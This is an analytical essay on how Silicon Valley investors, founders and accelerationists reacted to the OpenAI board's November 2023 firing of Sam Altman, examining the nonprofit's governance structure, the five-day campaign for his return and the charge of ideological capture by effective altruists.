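# How Silicon Valley investors and accelerationists reacted to the firing of Sam Altman

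## The firing, the reinstatement and the investors' legal position

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman was reinstated, and all but one of the directors who had voted to fire him were leaving the board. By then much of Silicon Valley had sided with Altman. Investors, founders and a loose movement of self-described accelerationists called the directors incompetent or driven by ideology, and some concluded that such a valuable company should never have answered to such a board.

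In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and the directors hire the chief executive, so anyone who invests enough has at least an indirect say in who runs the business. OpenAI's directors instead owed their legal duty to a stated purpose, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a human can, benefits all of humanity. Whether the investors had a legal claim in November 2023 depends on what they had been promised under this arrangement.

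### How the nonprofit controlled the company

OpenAI began in 2015 solely as a nonprofit. According to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, it announced commitments of $1 billion and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in its first few years. By 2019 its leaders had realized that computing power would cost billions, which nonprofits struggle to raise. So they set up a capped-profit subsidiary, which could take investors' money and pay them a return up to a fixed limit. OpenAI (2019) set the limit for the first round at 100 times the investment and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

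Control of OpenAI was separate from financial interests in it. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the structure as of September 2025. The board governed the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, the company that controlled the for-profit side. Investors and employees held their interests through a holding company below these entities, while Microsoft had a minority interest in the capped-profit company. The arrangement was much the same before the firing. Mathews (2023), in *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired*, described a chart from late 2022 that showed the nonprofit with full governance rights over the holding company.

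No investor had a vote on the chief executive because the directors who did the hiring and firing sat on the board of a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that nonprofit corporations do not have owners. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he also said choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important jobs, and that the board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and OpenAI's lawyers challenged his expertise on cross-examination, but this part of his testimony is close to a textbook account of a nonprofit board's role.

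OpenAI also had a rule to stop the board from filling up with people who stood to profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. (Mathews wrote in 2023 that no director could hold a stake at all. That is stricter than the rule OpenAI published in 2019; perhaps the company had tightened it since.)

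### What the investors had agreed to

In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote that every investor and employee signs an agreement that the company's obligation to its Charter, a statement of its principles, comes first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The paperwork opened with this condition in big purple boxes so that nobody would miss it. In the same announcement, OpenAI thanked two investors by name: the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm, Khosla Ventures.

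The capped-profit company's operating agreement, as quoted by TechRepublic, also warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Staff, who held their units through a separate company, got a similar notice. The cover page of that company's April 2023 agreement (Aestas, LLC, 2023) puts the duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". Altman signed the agreement as chief executive of the managing company, OpenAI GP, LLC.

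Some of this is standard legal language, since every startup warns its backers that it may never make a profit. But the Aestas notice also states that the company has no obligation to make one, and that it may put its cash flow back into research without owing its members anything. OpenAI had therefore reserved the right to forgo profit by choice. The promise was legally binding because OpenAI wrote the duty into the operating agreement, as Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, has stressed.

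The venture capital firms were in a particularly weak position. Mathews reported that Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Sequoia had bought in through tender offers, organised sales in which existing holders sell their shares to outsiders. (Given the 2019 announcement, Khosla Ventures must also have invested in another way.) They had no board seats and no control. Mathews also found nothing in the investment materials like a "key man" clause, which would have protected investors if a named executive left. Under the Aestas agreement, the managing company decides how many units staff may sell in a tender offer, at what price and to whom. So even the employee share sale then in preparation, which valued the company at about $86 billion, depended on an entity that the nonprofit owned. Thrive Capital, another venture firm with a stake, had no vote either. Fortune (2025)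 later wrote that investors in the subsidiary "had no voting rights over OpenAI's management decisions".

Microsoft had committed some $13 billion to OpenAI and had no board seat either. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the firing a minute before the public did, according to an Axios report cited in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023). Confino notes that shareholders can normally vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but OpenAI's could not.

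Microsoft did have the data centres where OpenAI trained and ran its models, and OpenAI needed more of its money. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Confino that OpenAI's backers had little to say under the governance rules but "a lot to say because they provide the capital". Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, testified at the 2026 trial that she had understood the nonprofit as "structured to resist pressure from investors". That was true on paper, but no formal rule obliged Microsoft to remain patient or the staff to keep working there.

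### Six directors, four votes

The board had eight members in March 2019. By November 2023, after a run of departures that included Hoffman's, it had six:

- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, chairman of the board and president of the company
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
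- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Four of the six directors, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, voted to remove Altman. The three outside directors needed a fourth vote for a majority, and it came from Sutskever, one of the three executives on the board.

In its public statement, the board gave only one reason for firing Altman, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered it in exercising its responsibilities (OpenAI, 2023). The directors gave no example, alleged no financial wrongdoing and mentioned no dispute over safety, though they reaffirmed their commitment to the mission. The board of a bank or an airline could make the same complaint in the same words about its own chief executive, since no board can oversee a business if it doubts what the chief executive tells it.

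The announcement also described a majority of the board as independent. The three independent directors had become a majority that day, when the departure of Altman and Brockman reduced the board from six members to four.

### Five days in November

The directors voted to fire Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

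- Friday 17 November: The board announces that Altman is out and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also strips Brockman of the chairmanship, expecting him to stay on as an employee. Brockman quits.
- Saturday 18 and Sunday 19 November: Investors, Tiger Global and Sequoia among them, work behind the scenes for Altman's return, and Murati tries to rehire both men. Late on Sunday the talks collapse. The board replaces Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman jobs.
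- Monday 20 November: More than 700 of roughly 750 employees sign a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever changes sides and backs Altman's return.
- Wednesday 22 November: OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman to come back as chief executive. A new initial board takes over, with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, in the chair, alongside the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only survivor of the old board.

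Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, was already reporting the deal before two in the morning Eastern time on the Wednesday, when it was still Tuesday evening in San Francisco. Either way the episode lasted five days, which is also the count that Fortune (2023) gave a week later. Longer figures probably come from a formality. OpenAI did not officially reinstate Altman until 29 November, and Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, accordingly has the return coming "two weeks" after the firing. (It was twelve days.)

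Altman returned as chief executive but did not at first regain his board seat, and the investors gained no seats either. *OpenAI Isn't Expected to Offer Microsoft, Other Investors a Board Seat*, by Efrati, Lessin and Holmes, named Microsoft, Khosla Ventures, Thrive Capital and Sequoia among the shareholders who would not get a seat. In messages to staff marking Altman's formal return, he and Taylor announced a single concession, a non-voting observer for Microsoft. Investors received conventional shares only in the restructuring of October 2025, which turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

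### Three charges against the board

People discussing the firing often referred to two movements. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement to do the most good with given resources, and many of its members work on catastrophic risks from AI. Followers of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a name chosen in response to effective altruism, want technology to advance as fast as possible, guided by markets. Accelerationists use "decel" as a dismissive word for anyone who wants to slow AI development.

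Critics of the board tended to make several accusations at once. During the week, Marissa Mayer, a former chief executive of Yahoo, posted that most companies of OpenAI's size and consequence have 8 to 15 directors, most of them independent and all with more board experience than OpenAI's. Her objection to the board's size was separate from her objection to the directors' inexperience, and would hold even if all six had been veterans. Critics also suspected the directors of acting on an ideology, and each of these three charges needs quite different evidence.

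The public record of those five days supports much of the charge that the board was incompetent. The directors surprised their largest backer, gave no details to support their one stated reason, went through two interim chief executives in three days and then agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever later agreed with the charge in part. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he tells OpenAI's lawyer that the process was "rushed" and attributes this to the board's inexperience "in board matters". But the board could have been right to fire Altman and still have handled it badly. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written while the outcome was still open, argued that the board had botched its role but that its worries about how companies build AI were sound.

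The claim of ideological capture is that the directors removed Altman because of their beliefs about the dangers of AI, and that their complaint about his candour was a pretext or an afterthought. Platformer noted that Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement. That makes the claim more plausible but doesn't prove it, and they cast only two of the four votes. The board's statement doesn't settle the matter either, because directors using a pretext would have written much the same thing. Memos and testimony would be needed to establish why the four directors voted as they did, and hardly any were public in November 2023.

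The structure can be criticized without faulting these particular directors. On this view, nobody should have the power to dismiss a successful founder while owing nothing to the company's investors. Confino makes the most practical version of this argument, that a board with a duty to shareholders would not ordinarily take a decision that risked losing hundreds of employees. That risk is a real drawback, but whether it is too great depends on what the mission board was protecting and whether a board of investors would have protected it. One bungled dismissal is weak evidence on that question, since boards that answer to shareholders bungle dismissals too. The investors' surprise is even weaker evidence, given the warnings in the purple boxes.

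## Ron Conway and Brian Chesky's campaign for Altman's return

Ron Conway and Brian Chesky, the two men Altman later thanked most for his return, had no position at OpenAI. Conway is an angel investor who was an early backer of Google, Facebook and Airbnb. Chesky is Airbnb's co-founder and chief executive.

Late on the Friday of the firing, Conway posted on X, calling it a "Board coup" unlike any since Apple's directors pushed out Steve Jobs in 1985. He described it as shocking and irresponsible, and wrote that it "does not do right by Sam & Greg or all the builders in OpenAI". Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal*, cite the post alongside a similar one by the Bloomberg writer Ashlee Vance, who wrote that it was as if Apple had fired Jobs after the iPhone became a record seller.

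### The Apple comparison

Jobs had recruited John Sculley from Pepsi to help run Apple. By 1985 Apple's Lisa and Macintosh computers were selling worse than expected, and the two men took their differences to the board, which sided with Sculley. Jobs left, though people still disagree about whether he quit or the board fired him. He started another computer company, which Apple bought in 1997, bringing him back.

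Vance's version shows a flaw in the comparison. Apple's directors moved against a founder whose products were disappointing, while OpenAI's removed a chief executive whose product was a huge success. That difference would be nearly decisive for directors with a duty to shareholders. Apple's board had to decide which man would make the company worth more, so the 1985 sales figures were directly relevant, even if its choice looks poor in hindsight. OpenAI's directors had to decide whether Altman was leading the company towards AGI that was safe and benefited everyone. ChatGPT's popularity doesn't settle that question, and a director worried about haste might even have counted it against him.

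On the Friday afternoon, the directors joined a call with about 15 OpenAI executives, and the two sides disagreed about the board's duty. *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times reconstruction syndicated in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of violating their fiduciary duty and told them, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Toner replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Her reply was sound as a statement of the board's legal position, but it was a terrible thing to tell frightened executives without any argument that OpenAI had reached that point.

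The board used its ordinary power to dismiss a chief executive, so "coup" is the wrong word. Conway had a stronger point about the "builders". The employees had accepted in writing that the mission came before their financial interests, so the board broke no promise to them by putting their shares at risk, but it still owed them some explanation. The comparison with Apple makes the OpenAI directors' procedure look worse than Conway's post suggests, because Jobs got to argue his side before Apple's board decided, while Altman joined a video call and learned that the vote had already taken place.

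### What Chesky and Conway did

Chesky and Altman had known each other since 2009, when Chesky went through Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that Altman later ran. In the Masters of Scale podcast episode *Brian Chesky on Airbnb’s emerging reinvention*, Chesky recalls learning of the firing from a WhatsApp group, probably the one in which more than 100 Silicon Valley chief executives were asking what Altman had done. Chesky texted Altman, who replied "So brutal" and said he didn't really know why he had been fired.

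Chesky then questioned Altman and Brockman on a video call. Once he was satisfied that this was not a criminal matter, he called Nadella at Microsoft, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Returned To OpenAI With Help From Company's Interim CEO* (2023), which retells a Wall Street Journal report. That evening Chesky declared his "full support" for Altman and Brockman on X, and later reposted Conway's "coup" message. Skift, a travel-industry news site, reported on his posts through the weekend.

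Altman's first thought was to start a new AI company with Brockman, but Conway and Chesky talked him out of it, according to *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025). Chesky urged him to put up a bit more of a fight, and advised him to tell people plainly what he knew and didn't know, blame nobody, and focus on the employees, though Chesky thinks Altman "was going to do all this anyway". Conway and Chesky also called the board to negotiate for Altman's return.

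The talks collapsed on Sunday night and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a friend of Chesky's who had mentored him in Airbnb's early days. Chesky says that he, Shear and some others then worked in the background "to get the board talking to Sam".

Chesky acted partly out of loyalty to a friend, but he was also one of the best-known founders, who as a group had an interest in how the dispute ended. He told the podcast that he wanted to show that "founders are protected to some extent" and did not want to invite more activism by boards. Airbnb had also worked with OpenAI, sending engineers to help build plug-ins for ChatGPT. During the weekend a source told Skift that Chesky might get a seat on the new board, but he never did.

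Chesky has since entered the AI business. *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky plans to start a new AI company* (Ghaffary, Ludlow and Lung, 2026) reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that he was setting up a lab to develop AI models while staying on as Airbnb's chief executive. Airbnb confirmed in a November filing that Chesky founded and controls the lab, according to *Airbnb can buy into Chesky’s AI lab as revenue grows 19%* (Dina, 2026). It also disclosed a deal, approved by a committee of its independent directors, that lets Airbnb join the lab's future funding rounds. Chesky has paid for the lab himself so far, according to The Information's *Airbnb Reveals New Details of Chesky’s Secretive AI Startup*. He may end up competing with OpenAI, but this is not evidence of what he wanted in 2023.

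### The share sale, Microsoft's offer and the letter

While Chesky and Conway made their calls, the board was also under pressure from OpenAI's staff and from Microsoft.

The planned employee share sale would have made many of the staff rich. The Wall Street Journal's *Artificial* (2024), a podcast series on OpenAI, reports that the firing immediately put the sale on hold. Employees who had expected a windfall for months now stood to lose it, and the obvious way to save it was to bring Altman back. Keach Hagey, a Journal reporter, also describes staff who found Altman inspiring and enjoyed the work. Money and loyalty both gave employees reason to want his return, so it is unclear how much each mattered.

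Microsoft gave OpenAI's staff somewhere else to go. Nadella suggested a job to Altman on the Saturday, and just before midnight on Sunday he announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new lab at Microsoft and invited their colleagues to follow. Employees could now threaten to leave together, which was less risky than quitting alone, for an employer that already had the computers they would need. The Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported from the 2026 trial that Microsoft's investments had bought it an exclusive licence to turn OpenAI's technology into products, although OpenAI kept the right to do so too. If the staff came over as well, Microsoft would have most of what it had paid for. Nadella testified that he wanted to protect the investment and fight for it.

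The letter's signatories threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. OpenAI later said that more than 95 per cent of its 770 employees had signed. This threatened the whole business, because an AI company without its researchers has little left except computers, which it mostly rents.

Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed the letter. When he changed sides, the directors lost the colleague who knew the company best. At the trial, he called his reversal "a Hail Mary" and said he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

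These pressures depended on each other. The letter would have been much easier to dismiss as a bluff without Microsoft's offer, and more of the staff might have been content to move to Microsoft if there had been no share sale.

### Would Altman have returned without them?

In a January 2025 blog post, Altman (2025) wrote of Chesky and Conway, "I am reasonably confident OpenAI would have fallen apart without their help". He said they worked around the clock and stopped him from making several mistakes, while making none themselves.

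This is a thank-you note, and an account Altman had given shortly before makes Conway and Chesky's part in his return look smaller. He told The Social Radars, a podcast by two Y Combinator veterans, that two directors called him the morning after the firing to discuss his return. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser identifies them as D'Angelo and McCauley and reports that they asked him to help stabilize the company. Altman replied that he would return if all the directors resigned immediately. He isn't proud of that answer, and said that if he had offered to negotiate over the board instead, "it would've been done that morning".

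If Altman is right, the board was ready to reverse its decision within a day, before Microsoft's public offer, the letter or Shear's appointment. The meeting with the executives had rattled the directors, customers were thinking of switching to rivals, and Google was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers. Conway's post and Chesky's calls probably made the board more nervous, but OpenAI's own executives had already threatened to resign that night. The advisers also seem either to have failed to prevent Altman's most damaging mistake of the weekend or never to have had the chance.

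Conway and Chesky have a better claim to two other contributions. On Friday night they persuaded Altman not to commit himself to a new company, which would have made a return much more awkward. After talks collapsed on Sunday, Chesky helped reopen them through Shear. The talks might have reopened without him, since Altman and Shear had been in the same Y Combinator class in 2005, and by Monday morning the letter had left the directors little choice but to negotiate. Altman says Shear also told the board he would resign, though whether Chesky influenced that is unknown.

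Pressure from staff and Microsoft would probably have defeated the board even without Chesky or Conway. But either Altman could have returned to OpenAI or most of OpenAI could have moved to Microsoft. Chesky and Conway may well have made Altman's return more likely, and in that sense his "fallen apart" remark is defensible. Chesky claims less, saying that people "way beyond me" found the resolution.

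### Microsoft and the new directors

Musk's lawsuit made public a text thread from Tuesday 21 November in which Altman asked Nadella, Microsoft technology chief Kevin Scott and Microsoft president Brad Smith about possible directors. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported on an unredacted version in May 2026.

Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, whom Altman's side had suggested to the board two days earlier. Scott proposed Bing Gordon, a games executive, but Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both because of their links to Microsoft's AI competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

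By evening Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, the three who later took over. Smith thought Summers was too "mercurial" and too risky. Altman also disliked parts of the deal, but wrote that he wanted to save the company and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

Musk's lawyers argued that the thread shows how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit board on which it had no formal role. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Each side had an interest in its reading because Musk was accusing Microsoft of aiding a breach of charitable trust.

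Nadella was right about the formal position, and the result partly supports him. D'Angelo had suggested Summers, the old board had encouraged Taylor's addition, and Smith's objection did not stop the deal. But Altman was asking for Microsoft's consent while Microsoft had an open job offer to nearly everyone at OpenAI, so a board could hardly ignore a serious objection from Microsoft. The thread is good evidence that Microsoft influenced the choice of directors, but weak evidence that it controlled the choice. It also shows that Microsoft judged candidates for a charity's board partly by whether they had ties to Microsoft's rivals, which has nothing to do with the charity's mission.

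Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's candidates had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He thought the board needed "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

### Was the board incompetent?

Nadella told the court that the board's handling of the firing was "amateur city". In December 2023 Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director and early investor, had called it "a failure of board governance" (Robison, 2023, *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*). Both men wanted Altman in charge, so they were not neutral. But Sutskever, who voted for the firing, has also called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

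Altman spreads the blame more widely. His 2025 post describes "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". Three directors, including Hoffman, had left earlier in 2023, and Altman believes the firing would not have happened if any one of them had stayed. The seats were still empty in November because he and the other directors could not agree on who should fill them. So if the board was too small and inexperienced, Altman was partly responsible. Chesky thinks Altman should also have been more open with his directors.

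The directors acted in secret because they feared that Altman would turn his network against them if he learned of the plan. They were right to worry about his network. By Saturday, more than two dozen supporters were at his house, lobbying for his return. But because the directors expected a powerful campaign against them, their lack of preparation is hard to excuse. They fired Altman in the middle of a share sale, with an interim chief executive who could not explain the decision, and without laying any groundwork with Microsoft.

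The directors' silence afterwards is harder to defend. OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised them to limit what they said publicly, and they told the executives that Altman had lied to the board but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Toner later told The Wall Street Journal that she did not want to interfere with the investigation then under way. That is reasonable for an interview given weeks later, but the investigation was part of the settlement, so it cannot explain the silence of the first weekend. Caution about public statements also doesn't explain why Murati, whom the board had chosen to run the company, had no answer when Nadella called her. Nadella then asked D'Angelo whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo said no and spoke in generalities.

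Microsoft's executives had to work out their own explanation for the firing. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason beyond the public statement. In an email that Sunday, Scott told colleagues that his "best understanding" was that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*).

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former directors said at the trial that they had removed Altman over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". If they had said this privately on the first afternoon, with an example or two, their decision might still have been reversed, but Murati would at least have had an explanation to give Nadella.

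## Vinod Khosla, the accelerationists and the charge of ideological capture

Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm was one of OpenAI's earliest investors, published an op-ed in The Information on 20 November 2023 that blamed the crisis on the board's "religion", by which he meant effective altruism. Accelerationists on X went further and accused the movement of having planned to take over OpenAI.

### Khosla's argument

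Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI* quotes Khosla's argument at length. He holds that the best companies are those whose founders set the vision and carry it out. Some founders turn out badly, but he thinks the good ones do far more good than the bad ones do harm. A career in policy, he argues, doesn't teach anyone how such companies work, and job titles like Toner's at Georgetown give "a false sense of understanding". Khosla says AI could provide free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child, and could do for human expertise what the steam engine did for muscle. He calls the risk of sentient AI destroying the world "vanishingly small" and compares it to the risk of an asteroid strike. He concludes that the directors misapplied a creed by endangering such large benefits over such a small risk.

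His view of founders makes sense for a venture capitalist. A fund that backs fifty companies can afford several bad founders, because each can lose only the money the fund invested, and one good founder may cover all the losses. OpenAI's directors had only one company and one chief executive to judge. If the company's own warnings about AGI were right, a bad founder could also harm people who had never invested in anything.

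The jibe about credentials applies to Toner at most, since the other three had backgrounds in technology companies. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* that half the people who voted to fire Altman held top jobs at multibillion-dollar companies they had helped to found. Ignorance of start-ups is therefore not an obvious explanation for what went wrong.

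Khosla repeated the argument more bluntly at a Fortune conference in December. Robison quotes him describing "misinformed board members applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". He thought the danger from China was orders of magnitude greater than that from sentient AI, which he said was "not worthy of a conversation".

Khosla had a great deal of money at stake. According to *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he put $50 million into OpenAI at a $1 billion valuation, double any first investment he had made in 40 years, and sent his fund's backers a letter of apology. That would have bought about 5 per cent of the company, worth $4.3 billion at the $86 billion valuation in the pending employee share sale, though later investors had presumably diluted his share. So he had an obvious reason to resent the board. But he also says he invested because he wanted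 another Western AI effort to compete with China's. He was recalling this years later, but it fits the ranking of risks in his op-ed, so he probably believed what he wrote.

### How much depends on the odds of catastrophe

The weakest part of the op-ed is the number that everything else depends on. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a more cautious OpenAI would delay the benefits of AI by a year, so 4 million people would die whom better medicine would have saved. Suppose also that the extra caution would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people.

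| Assumed chance of catastrophe | Lives caution saves, on average | Lives the delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 800 | 4 million |
| 0.5 per cent | 4 million | 4 million |
| 10 per cent | 80 million | 4 million |

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million, a figure in keeping with Khosla's asteroid comparison, caution causes far more deaths than it prevents, but if the chance is 10 per cent, it prevents twenty times as many as it causes. Researchers at the AI laboratories still dispute that probability in 2026.

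The extracts contain hardly any argument for Khosla's low estimate. The steam engine shows how large the benefits of a technology can be, but it is less helpful for judging the danger he dismisses, because the people he criticizes worry about systems that might pursue their own goals, which engines don't have. Khosla does list cyberwar and AI that manipulates voters among the "large and looming" risks, and a board worried about either would also need a chief executive who told it the truth.

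### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism was about eighteen months old when the board fired Altman. The Free Press traces it to a late-night conversation on Twitter in May 2022 between two anonymous users, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. Their early discussions drew fewer than ten listeners, and later ones drew as many as 10,000. In July 2022 they published a manifesto in which they told readers to stop fighting "the thermodynamic will of the universe" and embrace an unstoppable acceleration. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google researcher who had founded the computing start-up Extropic.

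By then the movement had wealthy supporters. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* lists Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, among them. It says accelerationists were clearer about what they opposed, chiefly AI safety and effective altruism, than about what they wanted. Andreessen's firm, a16z, held OpenAI shares.

The firing seemed to confirm what the accelerationists already thought. Lichtenberg (2023) reported in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday. Andreessen also reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, the founder of a Michigan manufacturing company, who told "doomer people" that they had "shot your shot with this ridiculous stunt" and would now be unwelcome in polite company. Beff Jezos replied, "This was always their plan. Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He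 advised his followers to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined".

Khosla accused the directors of bad judgment. He could be right even if all four were honest and had never discussed effective altruism with one another. Verdon's accusation is true only if people in the movement sought board seats to take control of the company and were waiting for their chance. His remedy is also odd, since a founder who picks directors for their loyalty to e/acc is doing what he accuses the effective altruists of doing.

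The Free Press, too, described the week as a contest between the two movements, and quoted an unnamed source as saying that almost all of the employees who threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset". An OpenAI employee did design the e/acc logo. But one anonymous source is poor evidence of what more than 700 people believed, and they also had a financial motive, because they stood to lose a share sale.

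### The directors' ties to effective altruism

Two of the four directors had close ties to the movement, as The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* describes. McCauley sat on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and she and Toner both sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Toner had spoken at effective altruism conferences and worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds much of the research on AI risk. The same foundation provided nearly $100 million to start her Georgetown centre.

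Shortly before the firing, an OpenAI spokesman told the news site VentureBeat that none of the company's directors were effective altruists. The denial is very weak evidence against capture. Perhaps neither woman called herself one, but a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism is an effective altruist in any sense that matters here. Lovely, who thinks critics were wrong to put most of the blame on the movement, called the denial "bullshit".

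The case is thin for the other two votes, those of D'Angelo and Sutskever. The news site Semafor had counted D'Angelo among those with deep ties to the movement because he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. But none of the long-standing members Lovely asked considered D'Angelo one of them. Lovely also searched the movement's main online forum and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. Sutskever feared that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but Lovely notes that Alan Turing did too. Altman shared the fear as well, and had signed a public statement on the subject that May.

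The closest thing to evidence for the plot Verdon alleged is how Toner joined the board. According to The Daily Beast, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky obtained a seat after the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million, and Toner later replaced him. A funder with strong views about AI risk therefore did gain influence over the company and pass it on to a former employee. But OpenAI accepted the money and gave Karnofsky the seat, which suggests this wasn't infiltration. McCauley joined the board in November 2018, five years before she voted to remove Altman, which makes it less likely that she joined as part of a plan.

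In *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, his testimony of October 2025, Sutskever says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited because he thought it unfeasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That changed when several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons. He also testified that he had at one point supported removing Toner, because he thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish an article praising Anthropic, a rival AI company. This is evidence against an effective altruist conspiracy, which would not normally depend on the vote of a man who had wanted one of its two supposed members off the board.

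### The talk of a merger with Anthropic

The most suggestive evidence for capture is Sutskever's testimony that, the weekend after the firing, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Former OpenAI leaders had founded Anthropic, and Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela help run it. Sutskever was very unhappy with the proposal, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic's leaders joined a call, where they expressed excitement but raised some practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

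OpenAI's lawyer brought out the personal connections in the same deposition. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. To a reader who already suspects ideological capture, these ties make it look as if a group of friends was handing OpenAI to Anthropic.

Toner disputes much of Sutskever's account, and neither version is conclusive. In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she had not made the call happen and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. The same article says Sutskever named her as the person who suggested the merger, but in the transcript he says he doesn't know which side approached the other.

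The timing of the merger talks is a bigger problem for the charge. They came after the firing, when executives were telling the board that OpenAI would collapse, and a board in that position might well look for another company to merge with. The directors' willingness to consider Anthropic does suggest that they trusted its leadership. But it would be evidence of why they fired Altman only if someone had raised the merger beforehand, and Sutskever doesn't describe anyone doing so.

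### What the directors, the review and the witnesses said

The Daily Beast inferred by elimination that the motive was ideological. An OpenAI executive had told staff that the firing was not a response to malfeasance, so the complaint about candour looked like a pretext. A chief executive can lose his directors' trust without breaking any law, but the inference was tempting in November 2023 because the board was not explaining its decision.

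Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, was the first person outside the board to contradict the ideological account publicly. Shear (2023) wrote that he had checked the reasoning before he took the job, and that the board did not remove Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". He had said he wanted to slow AI development sharply, so he had little reason to be embarrassed by a safety motive. But he was trying to calm the staff, he knew only what the directors had told him, and the word "specific" does not rule out a more general unease. Some reports at the time suggested such unease. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* cites a Bloomberg story, from an unnamed source, about disagreements over safety, commercialization and speed.

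The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about "product safety or security" or "the pace of development". It also found that the old board's public statement was accurate, that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". O'Brien and Hadero report that Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters the old board had acted in good faith.

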